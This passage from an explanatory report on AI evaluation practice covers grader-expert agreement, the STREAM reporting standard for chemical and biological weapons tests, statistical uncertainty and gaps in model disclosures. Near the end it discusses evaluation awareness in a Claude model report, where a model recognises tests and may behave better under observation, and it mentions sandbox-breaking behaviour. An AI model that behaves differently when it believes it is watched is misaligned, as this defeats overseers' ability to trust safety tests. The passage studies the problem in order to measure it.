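These results look much worse than HealthBench's, and the form of the criteria probably explains a good part of the difference. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria describe specific behaviour, while the Rwandan criteria were general, such as "understanding of local context". The graders also received no Rwandan guidelines, so they had to supply the local knowledge themselves. Graders can agree closely with experts when the experts have already turned their judgement into clear categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports 93.1% agreement with physicians, or 0.852 after correcting for chance, when a grader sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories.

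Cost will push developers towards automated graders. The Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive grader cost about $0.12. A reasonable compromise is to use the grader for criteria on which it has matched experts and to pay clinicians for the rest. In the Rwandan study, that would have left clinicians with at least seven of the 11 criteria.

### Building a grader from experts' reasoning

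Goldfarb and colleagues, who are all affiliated with the evaluation group Forum AI, describe a more careful way to bring a grader into line with experts. Their first application is how AI models report the news, including whether they cite good sources and treat political questions neutrally. The method has six steps:

1. Senior experts judge real AI answers in interviews and explain how they reached each verdict.
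2. A small internal group looks for reasoning that the experts share and turns it into written standards with rating scales.
3. Other experts apply the standards independently. If Krippendorff's alpha is below 0.67, the group looks for ambiguous wording and revises it.
4. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements, which produces a set of answers with final verdicts.
5. Engineers adjust the grader until it reproduces those verdicts about as well as the experts reproduce each other's. They may not change the standards at this stage.
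6. The grader judges a separate set of answers that the engineers didn't use for adjustment, and passes if its F1 is above 0.70.

Keeping the standards fixed in step 5 stops engineers from redefining a good answer as whatever the grader can recognise. The separate test set guards against overfitting.

| Judgement | Experts with each other (alpha) | Grader with final verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
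| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the 0.97 doesn't show that the grader outperformed the experts. These F1 scores also give common categories more weight. If all six source types count equally, the first score falls from 0.81 to 0.75. The experts' agreement on political lean was just below the 0.67 threshold.

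Agreement among HealthBench's physicians, at about 0.38, was well below the 0.67 threshold. HealthBench can still be useful, because deciding whether medical advice is adequate is harder than deciding whether a link leads to a newspaper or an academic journal. But a fixed threshold is risky, because a developer that dropped every criterion below 0.67 would keep those that are easy to judge and might lose the ones patients most need.

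Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their grader with two that AI coding agents had built without expert help. The expert-based grader had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were problematic, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't replace the experts' reasoning.

The comparison shows only that a model won't arrive at a panel's definitions on its own. The agents received neither the written standards nor any expert verdicts, and each invented its own five-point scale. Nothing they received indicated, for example, that the panel counted all commercial content as problematic. A third automated grader, given the written standards but no further adjustment, would have shown whether the calibration was worth the effort. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to separate the contributions in later work.

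Their grader was also much better at judging individual sources than whole answers. Its scores for an answer's overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores and were off by an average of 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 28 for the other two graders. This is a clear improvement, but the grader is still a rough guide to whole answers, which are what a publisher choosing between two AI products would want to know about.

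### Why agreement with experts is a ceiling

All these checks compare a grader with people, so they can't show that it is better than those people. If there is a right verdict and physicians' mistakes are independent, physicians who agree with each other 78% of the time would each be right about 87% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the Japanese example. A perfect grader would then disagree with an individual physician about one time in eight, and each disagreement would count as the grader's mistake.

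Williams and colleagues point out that, in their own results, the grader may be right when it disagrees with a clinician. This is more likely now that some AI systems diagnose difficult cases better than physicians do. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong, so this possibility is no reason to trust the grader.

A physician and an automated grader can agree perfectly on a wrong score if the criteria they apply contain mistakes. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected while adapting HealthBench came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a reply should have contained. Another rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice.

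The check also does not cover errors that no criterion mentions. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into answers to medical benchmark questions, including 500 from HealthBench, and found that rubric scores could miss clinically important errors. If a reply tells the parent to take the baby to hospital but invents a dangerous drug interaction, a grader can mark every criterion correctly and still take no points off for the invention. Adding criteria aimed at such errors helped, but the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers. Those flags may have been false alarms, or they may have caught real errors that nobody had noticed.

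Planting errors is still one of the better ways to get past the ceiling, because the researchers know what they changed and don't need an expert to confirm it. Diagnoses confirmed by later tests can serve the same purpose. Neither method can determine whether "call your doctor today" is urgent enough, because that depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. For such questions, the experts' verdict is itself the standard, and another panel might set a different one.

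Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether equally qualified experts would have reached substantially different verdicts. A second panel could test this by judging part of the test set without seeing the first panel's answers. If the grader agreed much better with the first panel than with the second, it would have learned the first panel's habits, and a hospital or publisher with different experts should not expect it to reproduce those experts' judgement.

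## What a report of an evaluation's limits should contain

An evaluation with disputed criteria, a lenient grader or very few test cases can still be useful to people who know about those problems. For example, a hospital that knows a triage test covered only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis can run its own test on strokes. It would have no reason to do so if it had seen only the score. Evaluators usually know at least some of their test's weaknesses. A reporting standard, an agreed list of what an evaluation report must state, gives them a reason to disclose those weaknesses and helps readers notice what is missing.

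In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed such a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to model reports, the documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. The three lead authors separately listed the faults they kept finding in model reports, merged their lists, and then asked 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for criticism. Each expert had experience with transparency standards, the design of such benchmarks, or research on chemical and biological misuse.

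STREAM has 28 criteria: three on the threat, nine on how evaluators built and graded the test, three on elicitation (the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance), three on the results, five on comparisons with people, and five on interpretation. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A reader can grade a model report by giving one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and zero otherwise. Information in another document doesn't count, so readers don't have to search for it.

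The score measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### What the test measures and leaves out

STREAM requires developers to name the capability each test measures and the threat it relates to, including who might misuse the model and how. For full credit, they must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and mention any major differences from real conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about novices with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The test covers fixing problems in virology experiments, which experts consider a necessary step, but doesn't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the score for a measure of weapons knowledge.

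A test can also provide strong evidence in one direction and weak evidence in the other. In another invented example, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the questions is unlikely to manage the real task. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would test further. If the report doesn't explain this, one reader might take a score of 75% as proof of danger, and another might take a low score on a very hard test as proof of safety.

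Developers also have to publish at least one question with an answer, and for full credit they must state whether it is typical. Otherwise they could show the hardest question and let readers think the whole test was like it. If they used only some of a benchmark's questions, they have to explain how they chose them.

A report must also disclose changes to someone else's benchmark. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it rewrote the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory procedures, as open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. That probably improved the test, but the result can't be compared directly with published multiple-choice scores.

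### Who wrote and graded the questions

Readers can't judge the grading if a report says only that experts graded the answers. STREAM therefore requires developers to report the graders' qualifications and affiliations and, for full credit, how many graders there were and how the developer recruited them. Developers also have to state whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, how many people graded each answer, and what happened when they disagreed. Under these rules, a report on InstructAI, the chatbot that advises lecturers, would have had to disclose that its developers took over the scoring from the teaching experts.

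The same applies to the answer key or rubric. If the developer helped an outside organisation write it, the model report has to describe the developer's part so that readers can judge how independent the test was.

A report should state how closely graders agreed, because their level of agreement limits how much a small difference in scores can mean. It should also explain how the evaluators handled disagreements. In one of STREAM's sample texts, the evaluators exclude 7% of the answers because three graders could not agree even after discussion. Readers need to know about these exclusions because they leave the score with little evidence of how the model handles borderline cases.

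Developers who use an automated grader have to name the underlying model, describe its instructions, and report whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of experts. For the comparison, the minimum is one sentence saying whether it was done, so that readers can tell a tested grader from an untested one.

### The version of the model and the effort to bring out its abilities

A low score on a dangerous task can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the evaluators used a poor prompt. The difference matters because a determined user may find a way round the refusals or write a better prompt. Developers following STREAM must state which version of the model they tested, whether it was the one they released, which safeguards were active, and whether they tried to get past them. For full credit, they must also describe how much effort they put into trying,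 for example in hours.

Testing only a version without safeguards may underestimate what a model can do. In one OpenAI model report, the version with safeguards scored better than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed the refusals had also made the model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

Their invented results for a single model show how much elicitation can matter:

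| Test conditions | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| Extra software to support the model | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| Extra software, more time and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 81.9% |

In another of their examples, human experts average 62%. If that were the same test, a developer could truthfully report that the model was below or above expert level, depending on which row it cited. Best-of-five scores are informative if a user could recognise the best answer, but a novice may not know which of the five would work.

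Evaluators can also make the opposite error. If they keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises, they may fit it to those particular questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. It also says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts may differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do.

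### Averages, worst cases and human baselines

STREAM lets evaluators choose the summary statistics, but says the average and the maximum are likely to be the most useful. The average describes typical behaviour, while the maximum matters in tests of dangerous capabilities because one very dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

Developers also have to report the uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs, without which a reassuring result can mean very little. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time. The probability of seeing at least one such answer is

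1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of runs. That is about 10% for ten runs and 63% for 100. A developer who ran the question ten times and saw nothing dangerous would therefore be very likely to report a clean result for a model that fails once in every hundred attempts.

A claim that a model is at "expert level" depends as much on the experts it is compared with as on the model. Under STREAM, developers have to state how many people took the test, what they specialised in, how much time they had and what they could look up. For full credit, developers also describe how they recruited and motivated the participants. The sample text describes 15 experts paid $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. Tired or poorly paid experts who skip the difficult questions would set a low baseline and make the model look better than it is.

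The experts' specialisation matters just as much. In the same example, microbiologists score 71.2% on questions in their own field and 58.3% on others, so a model that scores 65% would be below or above them depending on which questions the developer used for the comparison.

Developers without a human baseline have to explain why they lack one and offer another comparison. One option is to have experts agree, through a Delphi process, on which scores would be worrying. Another is to compare the model with earlier ones, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even after the series has become dangerous.

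### What would have changed the conclusion

STREAM requires a report to state what results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. This matters because a developer whose model exceeds experts on a weapons test can always argue afterwards that the test was too easy. The argument may be correct, but readers should trust it less if the developer came up with it only after seeing the score.

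In the sample text, the model's risk rating goes up if at least three of five warning signs appear. The signs include that the model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks, that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points, and that a majority of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards. The developer shares the list with the British and American government institutes before testing. It can still change its mind later, as long as it says so.

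Three further criteria prevent readers from assuming too much about the decision to release the model:

- **Future performance.** Developers predict how much better the model may perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways of using it, or over 12 to 24 months if they release its weights. Otherwise "below the danger threshold" can sound permanent.
- **Time.** They state how long the safety team had to consider the results. A reader may assume weeks of discussion when the team had two days.
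- **Disputes.** They describe any notable disagreement over what the results meant and how they dealt with it.

In the sample text on disputes, three of eight team members object to the "medium risk" rating, each for a different reason. An outside panel then votes two to one to support the rating, and the company keeps the rating but adds monitoring and brings forward the next test. A reader who saw only the rating would not know that the decision was close.

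Experts would probably value this criterion most, because it keeps their objection on record after a manager has overruled it. It is also the easiest to evade, since "no notable disagreements" may mean that everyone agreed, that nobody consulted the biologists, or that employees were afraid to object. A developer could make the statement more credible by letting outside experts write their own paragraph, which the company could answer but not edit.

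### Details too dangerous to publish

A complete account of a weapons-related evaluation could help someone build a weapon. It could contain instructions for a difficult step or little-known facts about a pathogen. A description of how the evaluators got past a model's safeguards could also help an attacker.

STREAM allows developers to leave such details out without losing points if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from it, called an attestation, in the model report. Developers can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. One sample answer hides four steps of a procedure but gives their length as about 600 words.

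The rule is a good compromise because developers can no longer justify an omission by secrecy alone. But readers now have to trust the third party, and an attestation can contain almost no information. "We received the prompts" is much weaker than "we ran the prompts ourselves and got similar scores". In a useful attestation, the third party would state what it examined, how long it had, whether its staff included biologists, and whether the developer paid for the work or could veto the wording.

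### Other reporting standards

NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance that the National Fair Housing Alliance commented on, covers automated benchmarks in any field. NIST announced the draft on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's July 2026 guide still linked to this draft, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version since. The practices are voluntary, and the guidance is written mainly for technical staff.

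According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, NIST's draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. NIST also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual questions, and mentions releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts would be especially useful to domain experts, who could read what the model did. When the Princeton researchers checked transcripts from a customer service test, they found that the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

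The International Network's guide complements NIST's draft but does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow all of the guide's advice on choosing and running a test and still draw the wrong conclusion from the score.

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a much shorter format in *EvalCards*. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found three kinds of problem: other researchers can't repeat the tests, readers can't find or understand the results, and nobody is clearly responsible for the claims. Their card summarizes the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, safety results, and any outside risk assessments. Gaps are easy to see in the card they filled in for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, where six of the 11 capability results have no metric and the safety section is empty.

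The sample cards have no columns for uncertainty or human baselines, so a buyer couldn't use them to check a claim of expert performance. But Dhar and colleagues want developers to provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will answer, and publish response deadlines. A doctor who finds an error in an answer key would then know where to send the correction.

Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for different kinds of study. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, so it would apply to the Kenyan trial of AI help for clinicians. DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use by clinicians, STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies, and TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in healthcare, such as the triage test of ChatGPT Health. Separate guidelines are useful because different kinds of study can mislead readers in different ways. A diagnostic study needs a trustworthy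 reference diagnosis, while a trial also needs a record of what clinicians did with the advice.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for trials, including the algorithm's version and updates, the origin of its training data, and how people worked with the system. Its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial begins.

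The paper argues that both guidelines assume a system that stays the same throughout the trial. A company may update a chatbot halfway through, and people in the control group may use one secretly at home. It therefore proposes 33 guidelines for trials that measure what AI access does to people's performance, which STREAM's criteria don't fully cover. NIST is working on the same subject. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. (SI stands for "super intelligence", and uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have the system's help.)

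*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research showing that journals that require authors to share data publish more reproducible results. It also cites a finding that, in fields with rules on sharing data and code, about a quarter of articles contain nontrivial coding errors. Sharing lets other people find such errors, even though it doesn't prevent them.

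This evidence supports requiring researchers to hand over data, but it is less relevant to checklists. Journals with strict rules may also attract more careful authors. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that CONSORT-AI or STREAM makes reports more complete, but it is a good reason to prefer standards that let outsiders check the data.

### Rewriting "85% on 300 questions, so expert level"

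Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 multiple-choice questions about how urgently patients need care. The model gets 255 right, and the developer announces that it performs at expert level.

The usual 95% interval for the score is

±1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 300) = ±0.040,

or about 81% to 89%. What that interval means depends on the question it is supposed to answer. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the agency distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on these 300 questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The simple formula is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again.

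Suppose the model always gets 240 of the questions right and has a 25% chance of getting each of the other 60 right. Its average score is also 85%.

| Number of runs | Interval for these 300 questions | Interval for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±4.0 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±3.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 points |

Repeating the test quickly shows how well the model does on these questions, but it hardly helps to predict how well the model would do on new ones. The evaluator needs more questions to predict that. A hospital wants to know how the model would do on new patients, so the last column is the relevant one.

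Now suppose that the 300 questions describe only 100 patients, each at three stages of an illness. A model that misunderstands a patient's illness will probably get more than one of the three wrong, so the questions aren't independent. If the correlation within each group of three is 0.3, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6.

The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 1.6, to about ±5 points, or 80% to 90%, because the 300 questions provide only as much information as about 188 independent ones.

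A report that compares a model with experts should also state how many experts were tested and how uncertain their average score is. Suppose 12 emergency doctors answered the same questions and averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 11 points between doctors. The 95% interval for their average is about ±7 points. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the model's 2-point lead runs from roughly −7 to +11, so the model may be slightly worse than these doctors or clearly better.

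With some more invented details, the developer could write:

> The released version of the model chose the right level of urgency for 85% of 300 multiple-choice questions (95% interval 80–90%). The questions describe 100 adults, each at three stages of an illness. The model answered each question once, without web search. Twelve emergency doctors from two British hospitals averaged 83% (76–90%) without a time limit, so the test does not show whether the model is better or worse than they are. Three other emergency doctors wrote the answer key and removed 14 questions they could not agree on. The model recommended too little urgency in six of 60 emergencies (10%, interval about 5–20%). Before the test, we decided not to recommend unsupervised use if this figure was above 5%, and we do not recommend it. One of the three doctors who wrote the key considered two of the six answers acceptable.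 The test does not cover children, taking a patient's history, or patients who leave out important facts.

The paragraph is much longer than the original claim, but a hospital can act on it. It also reverses the impression given by "expert level", which sounded like a recommendation even though the developer's own limit on missed emergencies ruled out unsupervised use.

### Doubts that no interval covers

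The interval of 80% to 90% describes only the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions, and it assumes that they are a fair sample of the cases that matter. Several other things could be wrong:

- The patients in the questions may be easier to assess than real ones.
- The answer key may contain mistakes. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that shares the key's misconceptions could beat it.
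- The questions may have been in the model's training data.
- A different prompt might produce a much higher or lower score.
- The 12 doctors may be unusually good or bad, since both hospitals volunteered.
- The developer may have tested several versions of the model and published the best result.
- The company may change the model after the test.

A test with 3,000 independent questions would have an interval of only ±1.3 points, but all these doubts would remain. A narrow interval can even mislead readers into thinking that the evaluators have dealt with every problem. Evaluators can't quantify most of these problems, but they can report which ones they checked and what they found.

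An average also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to report how severe the failures were and how bad the worst ones could get, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

They also want to know whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. If the 45 wrong answers always concern patients with heart problems, a hospital can send those patients to a doctor, but it can't do that if the model fails on different patients in every run. NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent in whether they answered a given question correctly when the questions were about simple tables than when they were about logical fallacies.

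More accurate models are not necessarily much more reliable. The Princeton team tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while overall reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now at least a year old and the researchers call their findings preliminary, so a buyer should ask for repeated runs of the current model.

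Experts' judgments of difficulty are also an uncertain guide to what is difficult for models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the writers had rated a question and how hard it was for 22 models. A developer who calls a test "expert-level" because experts find it hard may therefore mislead readers about what the model has achieved.

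### Whether checklists invite box-ticking

The obvious objection to a list of required disclosures is that developers can complete it without properly informing readers. A developer under pressure to release a model could answer each item in as few words as possible, publish a high transparency score, and leave readers more confident than they should be. A longer list of disclosures would not necessarily have stopped Volkswagen from manipulating the emissions tests of its diesel cars, a case McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning.

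McCaslin and colleagues made avoiding superficial compliance one of their four design goals. They removed items that had no clear value to an outside reader and replaced vague questions with specific ones. It is easy to answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with general reassurances, but harder to evade a question about the test writers' experience in the field or whether anyone independent checked the answer key. A report must include all the information in the minimum to earn half a point, and they consider a model report insufficient for outside scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion.

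To keep the work manageable, they also made many items short enough to answer in a few sentences and supplied a template with blanks to fill in. This is a sensible response to box-ticking, because people are more likely to answer carelessly when a form requires weeks of extra work.

The design has gaps, though, because developers can get full credit for some omissions by explaining them. If they never compared the automated grader with experts, a brief reason is enough, and if they didn't register their predictions in advance, they only have to admit it. This is right for a reporting standard, since disclosing an omission is more useful than leaving it out of the report, but it means that two model reports with the same score can describe tests of very different quality. Some requirements also apply only "where applicable", and an outsider often can't tell whether they applied.

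A checklist's total score is therefore its least useful part. A regulator or buyer would do better to read the individual answers with a domain expert, who can tell whether "a brief reason" is a good one. A biologist would know whether recruiting ten virologists was really impossible, and an emergency doctor would know that a triage test without children leaves out a large part of the work.

No wording can prevent false answers, so some of the answers need to be checked. After publication, a third party with access to the hazardous details could pick three criteria at random, ask for the underlying records, and publish what it found. The developer would not know in advance which three would be picked, so it would have a reason to answer correctly for every criterion.

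## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A hospital that looks for the details described in the previous section will usually not find them. The broadest evidence comes from Evaluation Cards, an online tool that collects public benchmark results and shows what is missing from them. To decide what a report should contain, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*EVALUATION CARDS*, 2026) drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff (ten, according to their abstract). They then applied the resulting list of fields to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

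| What a reader needs | What the public results offer |
|---|---|
| The settings for repeating a test | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| Documentation of the benchmark | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the 28 fields |
| A second source | For 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party has reported a score |
| Agreement between sources | Where several organisations reported the same metric, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups |

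The first of these tests is lenient, because a result on an ordinary benchmark passes if it comes with two settings. These are the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much answers vary between runs. A low maximum can cut an answer off before the model reaches its conclusion, so a reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell a wrong answer from an unfinished one. For 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

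The median documentation score of 10.7%, equivalent to three fields out of 28, probably understates what benchmark developers have disclosed. The tool takes its information about benchmarks from cards that another program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching card. The median benchmark therefore has no card, and its low score may partly mean that the tool did not use the paper that describes it. One field, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, is always empty because it depends on developers volunteering the information. The 10.7% is a better guide to what people find when they look up a score in these sources, which is often little more than the score. Most of the information the fields cover, including the definition of the construct, the intended uses and the known limitations, is missing.

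The differences between organisations are harder to dismiss. Some may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error, and the 181 groups are a small and possibly unusual sample. But nearly every score comes from a single party, so readers can rarely check whether anyone else would get the same result.

Reuel and colleagues' tool lists the gaps without grading anyone. For readers without a technical background, it describes each gap in a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A hospital manager can show a supplier that sentence and ask for the prompt.

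### Academic papers about older models

Buyers who distrust developers' own scores can turn to academic studies, but these have similar gaps. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, education, coding and scientific reasoning, plus a large group from other fields. They used an AI model to select 18,574 papers from 112,303 records in OpenAlex, a research database, and to extract details from each paper. Two people checked a sample of the model's work.

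To measure how far behind the papers were, they used an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = index of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran the test − index of the best model they tested.

The median gap among the papers was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who measured the age of the models in medical papers, also found that the lag was widening.

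A positive gap is unsurprising, because nobody can test a model that is better than the best one available. The size of the gap matters more, but it is uncertain because most papers don't state when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

| Assumed date of testing | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
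| 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The 746 papers in the last row may come from more careful researchers with better access to new models, so 3.52 could be too low for the field as a whole. But a reader who quotes the 10.45 should also mention the assumption behind it. An older model may also be the right one to test, for instance if it is the one a hospital uses.

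The evidence on missing details doesn't depend on the index. Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve the full text of about a quarter of the papers.

| Detail | Share of full-text papers that report it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether its reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether it could use tools | 5.6% |
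| Every model setting that applies | 1.2% |

None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers reported every setting. So a teacher who reads that a model marks essays badly usually can't find out whether the researchers had turned off the feature that lets it reason before answering.

Stricter journals may get better reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model's version and 50.9% gave the date. But only 6.3% reported whether the model had web access, which can greatly affect its answer to a question about a new drug.

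The abstracts omit even more. About 52.5% of them draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model tested, and the share has risen each year. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case, in which a study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads only the headline cannot tell that the result concerns a small, old model.

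After adjusting for field, year and journal, the audit found that the models tested in papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than those in papers with positive ones. This does not support the suspicion that sceptical researchers choose weak models to get the result they expect.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments, so they also don't know whether newer models would have changed any particular paper's conclusion. Their audit shows that readers often can't tell which system a claim is about, not that the claim is wrong.

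As a remedy they propose VERSIO-AI, a reporting checklist of 13 items. Three of them form a core that they estimate would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers:

- the exact version of the model;
- the level of capability that the paper makes claims about, which has to match the model tested;
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode.

For a triage study, an author could write: "We tested the free version of the chatbot available on 3 March 2026, with reasoning switched off. Stronger models were available, so our results apply to this version and not to AI in general." A journal could easily require a statement like this on its submission form.

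The checklist is meant to supplement guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM. Its core covers only the system under test, not the answer key or the rubric. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat the audit in 2028, but they point out that a smaller gap then would not prove that the checklist caused it.

### How developers word their limits

Model reports vary much more than academic papers do, because until recently few rules governed what they should contain. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that developers provide model cards inconsistently and that many cards omit safety evaluations entirely. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions, according to 2026 AI Index figures cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

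The reports that do discuss limits differ in how useful the discussion is. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini warned that the capability tests gave only a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. The warning is correct and tells readers the likely direction of the error. But it would be true of almost any model, and it doesn't indicate whether the model could do slightly better or far better with more effort.

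Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a more specific example. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, by the news site Help Net Security, reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

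The report also quantifies the problem. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

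Good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence than it looks. As cheema objects, readers can't work out how much weaker, because Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the tests, they will show a rate of about 1.1% instead of 2%, which is a tolerable error for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, they will show 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate.

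The error could also go the other way, since a model may misbehave more readily when it represents a situation as fictional and therefore harmless. Anthropic could estimate the error by suppressing that representation, running the same situations again and publishing both rates of misbehavior. The estimate would be rough, because suppressing one representation may disturb others.

Two months earlier, in its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. This is more informative than a caveat at the end of a chapter because readers can see that the uncertainty affected the rating, although they still have to guess how far apart "very low" and "low"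 are.

### Biology experts and a missing threshold

The Mythos 5.2 report also shows what domain experts can add to a statement of limits. Anthropic had teams work on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then judged the teams' reports. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

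- No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The graders estimated that producing the same work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the two scenarios that Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were, and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

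Only somebody who knows the research could make the last point, and it is more useful than the scores. A reader learns that the model speeds up reading and calculation, but that its users still need good judgement. A future evaluator also learns to watch for a model without this weakness, which would be considerably more dangerous.

The time savings may be inaccurate because they are the graders' and participants' own estimates, and people are often bad at judging how long a task would have taken under other conditions. According to the report, the teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the 3 out of 10 may understate what the model can help people do with better software.

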